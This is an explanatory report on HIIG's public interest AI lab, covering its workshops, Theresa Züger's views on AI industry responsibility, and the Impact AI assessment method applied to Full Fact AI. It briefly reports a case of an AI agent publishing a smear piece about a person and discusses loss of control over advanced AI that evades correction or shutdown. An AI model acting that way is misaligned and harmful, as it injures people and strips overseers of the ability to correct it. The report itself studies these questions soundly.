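Having more women in development teams would address only part of the problem. Many women are harmed by how others use AI, for example to make fake nude images of them, a subject HIIG has published on. Bringing more women into AI companies wouldn't by itself stop people from making these images.

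### Workshops, a card game and capacity building

The lab's public work consists mostly of workshops and teaching materials. By October 2026, HIIG listed 16 events on the lab's page, five of them from August to October 2020. The events included a session on automated tools in recruitment, two webinars on the world map of public interest AI, and an "edit-a-thon" where participants worked on a toolkit about AI and overlapping forms of discrimination. Participants varied by topic and included researchers, companies, activists and members of the public.

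The AI Compass grew out of two workshops the lab held in the autumn of 2022 on how to explain AI in human terms, and a hackathon in February 2023 to develop ways of doing this. Visitors could try out two explanatory models that September. People outside the university therefore helped design the card game as well as play it. The lab found this much harder to arrange for Simba.

The lab also runs activities for narrower audiences. In November 2024 it presented the foundation module of "Unpacking AI", a short certificate course. At the re:publica conference in May 2025, the Human in the Loop? team ran an escape game about whether people or machines should decide.

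The newest activity is HIIG's pilot with the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Capacity building usually means helping institutions and countries gain the skills and resources to use and govern AI. The network's members are research and training centres rather than individual citizens, so it could reach people whom a workshop in Berlin cannot. The project has produced few results so far because it is still a pilot.

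There is little evidence of what effect any of this had. HIIG gives dates and topics for the lab's events, but no attendance figures and no measure of what participants learned. A short, simple test before and after a round of the AI Compass would show whether players understand AI better afterwards. The roundtables may have created the new connections that Schulz hoped for in 2020, but a list of events can't show whether any lasted.

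The list also ends in October 2025, around the time HIIG began to turn the lab into a space for exchange. The exchange continued at events that other organisations hosted. In 2026, Züger moderated a session at re:publica in May and another on AI and democracy at a summit in June, and she appeared on several panels.

### Züger on responsibility and human extinction

Outside the lab, Züger is also deputy chair of a UNESCO expert committee on communication and information and sits on several juries, including one for the Civic Innovation Fund. Her views on the AI industry go further than the advice in the Civic Coding study.

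She explained them in April 2026 in Döbereiner's interview *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, for a magazine on development policy. The title expresses her objection to the idea that AI is neutral and that everything depends on how people use it. In her view, this idea hides the data centres, the supply of minerals and the workers behind the technology. Many of the people who train AI and moderate content earn little and suffer severe psychological stress. Poorer countries bear much of the burden, while the profits go mainly to Western countries, especially the United States.

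Züger doesn't reject AI altogether. She distinguishes generative AI, such as chatbots, from older systems that recognise patterns and generally need less data. These older systems already help researchers observe animals and plan reforestation. But she warns of rebound effects, where a company saves resources with AI and then uses the savings to expand. She therefore thinks people can judge the benefits of individual projects more easily than those of AI as a whole. She also accuses powerful people in the industry of promoting anti-democratic ideologies, and names Elon Musk as someone who wants to replace the state apparatus with automation. She argues that Europe has the chance and the responsibility to develop an alternative.

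In the same interview, she says that nobody can blame AI itself for anything, because people always decide to use it. This helps explain the headline of Bergt's *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (2026), an interview the Berlin newspaper *taz* published on 19 September. The headline quotes Züger as saying that the main problem is irresponsibility. In its summary, the newspaper adds that technology executives who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility, and that AI for the public interest is needed. The summary is in the newspaper's words, though it presumably reflects her argument.

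The charge is plausible for some executives. If the danger comes from a future machine with a will of its own, a company's present decisions about energy, wages and surveillance can look minor. It also seems odd to warn the public about a technology while racing to build it. But someone who believes their product could kill everyone has more responsibility for it.

An executive's motives also don't settle whether the warning is true, and some of the people who give it have no AI company to protect. Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit research institute in California and co-wrote a book on the subject, argued in acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would end all life on Earth. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about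 the risks. Züger's charge, at least as *taz* summarises it, concerns only executives, so it gives no reason to dismiss Soares or Hinton.

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, made a better objection, one about the evidence, in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025). She complained that none of the prominent people issuing warnings had explained what in their data indicated that superintelligence might develop soon. AI has become much more capable since then, so her objection is weaker now. It also concerns timing more than whether people could control such a system once it existed.

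The lab does not appear to work on loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. None of the projects that HIIG lists for the research focus is on this subject. HIIG's wider topic page, *Artificial intelligence and society*, covers democracy, the environment, deepfakes and a case in which an AI agent published a smear piece about someone. The article on that case deals with who is legally responsible. The closest project is Human in the Loop?, which studies whether people can still overrule a machine, but only for loans, social media posts and aircraft, where the system is not trying to avoid correction.

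## How does the lab assess whether an "AI for good" project does good?

Through Impact AI, Züger's team is trying to find out what individual AI projects do for the public interest and sustainability. Impact AI has €1,799,900 for five years, according to the VolkswagenStiftung project database entry *Evaluating the Impact of AI for sustainability and public interest*.

Many AI projects claim social benefits that are rarely checked. HIIG's *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026) covers 98 projects that claim to serve democracy, for example by summarising discussions, detecting misinformation or monitoring public spending. The team took 24 of them from a list of 50 that the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global problems, had chosen from 770 submissions. The team looked at every project's website, but only to confirm that the project made the claim. It was hard to tell from the websites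 alone which projects were still active and what they had achieved.

Some claims are never tested. Members of Colombia's Zenú Indigenous community built "Gaitana", an AI avatar for two candidates in the parliamentary elections of March 2026. The candidates would have left all their decisions in parliament to a platform that gathers opinions and builds consensus in the community, but neither won a seat.

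Abeba Birhane, founder of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, made a more basic criticism in her 2025 essay *The False Promise of "AI for Social Good"*. Züger and colleagues cite it for the point that such projects give too little attention to underlying problems, such as the exploitation of data workers and natural resources. A robot might clear a lot of litter from the seabed and still depend on badly paid people who labelled its training images. To address this criticism, an assessor has to look at how a team built its system as well as what the system does.

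### Why the method combines public interest and sustainability

Impact AI judges projects by two standards, the public interest and sustainability. It takes this idea from the political scientist Helmut Weidner. In a 2002 discussion paper for the WZB, one of HIIG's founding institutions, he argued that neither is enough by itself to solve global problems.

A public usually deliberates about its own interests at a particular time. A town could discuss a new data centre fairly and approve it, although much of the harm would fall on people elsewhere or in later generations. Sustainability includes those people because it requires justice between generations as well as among people alive today. But its social, environmental and economic goals can conflict, and it offers less help in deciding between them. Public interest theory adds a procedure for that, in which the people affected negotiate.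 Weidner therefore gave the two concepts equal rank and concluded that neither is possible without the other.

Züger and colleagues rank the sustainability goals using the "wedding cake" model, which puts the environment at the bottom, as the layer on which society depends, and the economy on top. They also refer to planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine processes in the Earth system beyond which the risk of large-scale environmental damage increases.

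This ranking makes sense at the scale of the planet but is harder to use for a single project, because almost any fact-checking tool or wildlife tracker will have a tiny effect on a planetary limit.

### How an assessment works

Züger and colleagues described the full procedure in January 2026. It starts once the people who run a project agree to take part. The assessors read public material, such as research papers, news articles and the project's social media. They also ask for documents on the project's funding, earlier audits, models and data. After independent experts brief them on the field, the assessors adapt their questions to the case.

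Four interviews form the core of the method. Together they cover 68 topics and 218 questions.

| Interview | Who answers | What the assessors want to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project governance | Organisational lead | What the project wants to achieve, its theory of change, and why it uses AI |
| Project sustainability | Organisational lead | Who can use, criticise or shape the project, what harm it could do, and how it will keep going for the next three to five years |
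| AI system facts | Technical lead | What kind of model it is, how well it performs, and where the data came from |
| AI system sustainability | Technical lead | Discrimination, privacy, security, energy use, hardware, and whether others can reuse the model and data |

The assessors ask some unusually direct questions, such as whether the team seriously considered options without an algorithm, and how the project would look if money, natural resources and technical infrastructure were scarce. They also ask whether AI systems built on exploitation could ever be in the public interest, which is close to Birhane's objection. A team's answer can show whether it has thought about the problem, though not whether such systems could be in the public interest.

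Where it seems useful, the assessors also interview users or people whom the system affects. They transcribe the recordings and label each passage with the criterion it concerns, adding new labels for subjects they didn't expect. They then answer a question for each of 32 criteria and rate the project's performance on a five-step colour scale from green to red. The criteria fall into six clusters:

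| Cluster | Number of criteria | One of the questions, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 7 | Is there convincing evidence that the project has achieved the outcomes it wanted? |
| Transparency and participation | 4 | Can third parties validate the project? |
| Model and data | 4 | Did the team evaluate the model in enough detail? |
| Social sustainability | 10 | Do users decide for themselves whether to use the system? |
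| Environmental sustainability | 4 | Did the team sufficiently consider energy use and emissions? |
| Economic sustainability | 3 | Can others reuse the model, if that is suitable? |

The environment comes first in the theory but has only four of the 32 criteria, and Züger and colleagues do not weight the criteria to compensate. A reader who counts green fields will therefore give social questions more than twice the influence of environmental ones. The team wants the ratings to start a debate, so perhaps nobody should count the fields, but a coloured chart makes it tempting.

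### Who developed it, and what changed in 2026

The team took about eight months to develop the method. It collected possible indicators from 15 core sources, including UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and templates that developers use to document models and datasets. It then sorted them into interviews and cut overlapping questions. Finally, it tested the method on an AI project at HIIG and fixed unclear questions.

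Two NGOs took part. Greenpeace Germany contributed its knowledge of environmental issues. Economy for the Common Good, which promotes an economy that serves the public interest, had practical experience from auditing companies. The team met them about six times during those eight months.

HIIG also set up a council of 11 outside experts to help improve the method and discuss the results of 15 case studies over five years, according to *Impact AI* (2025), HIIG's web page about the council. The members include Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs at the company Hugging Face, and Mophat Okinyi, who campaigns for African tech workers and sits on the steering committee of a content moderators' union. Okinyi's presence matters because "AI for good" projects tend to overlook data workers, among others. But the council had met only once, online, by the time the team published the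 method, so it probably had more chance to comment on the method than to shape it.

In an early version of its *Impact AI* project page, HIIG described an "auditing method" and wanted organisations to be able to evaluate themselves or have trained experts do it. By late 2026, HIIG was calling it an "assessment", with seven steps and 25 criteria. Outsiders now have to carry out each assessment or at least take part in it. This is an improvement, because organisations have an obvious reason to rate themselves generously.

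HIIG doesn't explain on the page why it reduced the criteria from 32 to 25, though it also published a discussion paper in 2026 on how it developed and applied the method. The team had always planned to refine the method with each case. The United Nations' list of principles for its own use of AI probably influenced the revision. Züger told Döbereiner in April 2026 that the list had inspired the criteria, although it was not among the 15 core sources in January. The list covers, for example, whether a system is necessary and appropriate, or whether a much simpler solution exists.

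A shorter list would also be easier to teach. HIIG plans to run a fellowship in summer and autumn 2027 in which journalists, civil servants, company staff and others will learn the method and apply it to a real system.

In 2026 State, Züger and Winter also published the AIMS templates for documenting the social, environmental and economic sustainability of AI systems. In January they had found established templates for describing models and datasets, but no single framework for environmental effects that they could build on. The AIMS templates presumably address this gap, and they could also make assessments less work, because a team that has already recorded its energy use doesn't have to reconstruct it for an interview.

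### An example: Full Fact AI

The first project in the series is Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. It helps journalists and fact-checkers monitor the media and find claims worth checking. HIIG's 2026 assessment report covers the project's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations.

The charity Full Fact has used machine learning since 2016. In 2019 its engineers adapted BERT, a Google language model, to recognise types of claims, using tens of thousands of human-labelled examples. The model processed more than 300,000 sentences a day, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes newer experiments with generative AI, mainly for health claims in videos. The generative model picks out passages that make specific claims, give advice or use emotive language,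 and the tool ranks them. Fact-checkers then watch the relevant parts and decide whether to check anything.

Applying the January criteria to this public information makes it clearer what the ratings depend on. The judgements below come from doing this and are not HIIG's.

Full Fact AI would probably get a green for its goal and its reasons for using AI. People need to know when a politician's claim is false, and a small team can't read 300,000 sentences a day. The limits on the software are also sensible. Full Fact doesn't ask AI to decide what is true or to write articles for publication, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. If the software flags a harmless sentence, a fact-checker loses a little time, but nobody publishes a false verdict.

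Missed claims are the bigger risk, because a fact-checker who relies on the ranking may never see them. The performance rating would therefore depend on error rates, which are a question for the technical lead. Ideally, there would be separate rates for each language, because a model that works well in English can miss many more claims in Arabic. Full Fact (2025) says organisations in 40 countries have used the tools in English, French and Arabic.

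The impact is harder to judge. Full Fact's theory of change presumably has several steps: the software finds a claim, a person checks it, an organisation publishes the result, and the public is better informed or the speaker corrects the claim. The number of countries and sentences only shows how much people use the software. Full Fact also describes how the tool found the section with serious vaccine misinformation in a popular two-hour podcast. That surely saved time, but it is one case and doesn't show whether listeners learned of the correction. On this evidence, a middle rating seems fair. For a higher rating, Full Fact could report how many flagged claims its users went on to check, and how many corrections followed.

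The environmental rating could change with the technology. BERT is small by today's standards, while large generative models need far more computing power for each text. Full Fact is trying them because they can answer general questions about long documents, such as a full video transcript. It would be useful to run both kinds of model on the same videos and use the larger one only where it finds important claims that the smaller one misses.

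The criteria conflict over funding. Other organisations need a paid licence to use Full Fact's tools, which makes reuse harder, but licences also help fund maintenance, which many public interest projects fail to secure money for. Full Fact has several other sources of income, including donations and payments from Meta. It also shared a $2 million Google grant with the fact-checkers Africa Check and Chequeado and the Open Data Institute, according to Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant*. Working with fact-checkers abroad should help its rating for co-design, but relying on companies whose platforms spread some of the misinformation is a risk to its independence.

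Google was HIIG's main funder until 2023, and the lab built a similar claim-spotting tool. Neither connection is evidence of bias, and experience with such a tool probably helps an assessor ask good technical questions, but both are worth disclosing to readers of the assessment.

HIIG has not published results for the other two democracy cases. By April 2026 the team had audited two projects by established NGOs, one on disinformation (presumably Full Fact AI) and one on how people form political opinions. The next audit was to cover digital administration. The team originally planned three cases a year starting in 2025, or six by the end of 2026.

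### How much can the ratings show?

Projects take part voluntarily. HIIG's call for 2027 is open to non-profit and commercial organisations that publicly claim to serve society or sustainability. Their system must already be in operation and stay in use for at least another year, which rules out prototypes like the lab's own. Participants get independent feedback, which will mostly attract teams that expect to do reasonably well or want to improve. The secretive Dutch ministry behind SyRI, for example, would probably not have applied. So even 15 cases can't show how good "AI for good" projects are on average.

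An assessor with no legal power to demand documents will find it hard to avoid relying on projects that volunteer. HIIG could partly correct for this by publishing how many projects it approached and how many refused. It should be able to count the refusals, since it chose its democracy cases from the list of 98.

A second difficulty is that all four core interviews are with the project's own staff, who know the most about the project but also have the most to lose from a bad rating. Züger and colleagues compensate for this with documents, outside experts and, in some cases, interviews with users and affected people. They also plan to run experiments on models and data where they can get access, which would help a lot because the experiments could reveal errors that the technical lead doesn't know about. Making interviews with users compulsory would also help. Given the lab's emphasis on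 deliberation, it seems odd that the assessors can finish without hearing from anyone outside the team who uses the system or is affected by it.

A deeper problem is that many of the criteria are worded to assess how well a team has thought about an issue. For energy, the team must have "sufficiently considered" use and emissions, and for hardware certificates it is enough to have considered using them. A team with a large footprint that has thought about it carefully could therefore get a better colour than a team with a small footprint that has never considered it. Only one of the 32 criteria deals directly with whether the project has achieved its intended outcomes.

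This emphasis fits the lab's view that the public interest is a matter of good procedure, but fits less well with the project's promise to measure impact. In an earlier blog post, HIIG said the method would combine indicators such as energy efficiency and emissions with a qualitative evaluation. The assessors do ask for such figures, and readers would learn more if the published chart showed the figures next to the colours.

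Tailored questions make it harder to compare projects. Züger and colleagues reply that most questions and all the criteria stay the same, and that a rigid questionnaire would produce less insight. In their first two audits, they found that even projects with similar aims needed some questions of their own, for instance about side effects. Their reply is convincing about the topics covered, but two projects can answer the same question and still face different standards, because "sufficient" and "convincing" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. The team knows this and wants to write best-case and worst-case descriptions for each criterion. Until then, it could have two groups rate the same interviews separately and check how often they choose the same colour.

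### Legal audits and the SustAIn criteria

Compliance auditors check whether a system meets the law, for example on data protection, discrimination or risk management. Impact AI's assessors examine whether a project achieves something good, which the law rarely requires. A fact-checking tool could satisfy every data protection rule and still be useless. The assessors consider the legal situation when they prepare, but they don't certify compliance or award a label. Züger and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, with the law as the minimum that every project must meet.

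The most similar work is SustAIn, a German project on sustainable AI. *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), from IÖW, a Berlin institute for ecological economics, proposed 13 criteria for the social, environmental and economic effects of AI systems. A later version has 19, and providers can assess themselves with an online questionnaire. Züger and colleagues drew heavily on this work when they drafted their method. Their method adds the public interest, covers all types of models instead of only those that learn from labelled examples, and uses open questions where SustAIn's indicators allow relatively simple yes-or-no answers.

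Open questions make it harder to conceal problems with a simple "yes", but they take far more work. If HIIG completes all 15 cases, the grant comes to about €120,000 per case, though it also pays for developing the method and sharing the results. A self-assessment takes a provider perhaps a few hours. SustAIn's approach therefore suits many projects that want a quick idea of their weak points, while Impact AI suits a few whose claims are important enough to justify the expense.

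Neither can force a project to change. In a 2024 paper on AI auditing, Birhane and colleagues complained that people often treat audits as "an academic, intellectual exercise" with no link to real consequences. Züger and colleagues quote the complaint and accept that it could apply to them. They respond by giving each project recommendations, presenting the results in a form people outside universities can use, and making broader demands once they have enough cases to compare. They also wrote a theory of change for Impact AI itself. The easiest way to test that theory would be to return to Full Fact after a year and check which recommendations it has followed.
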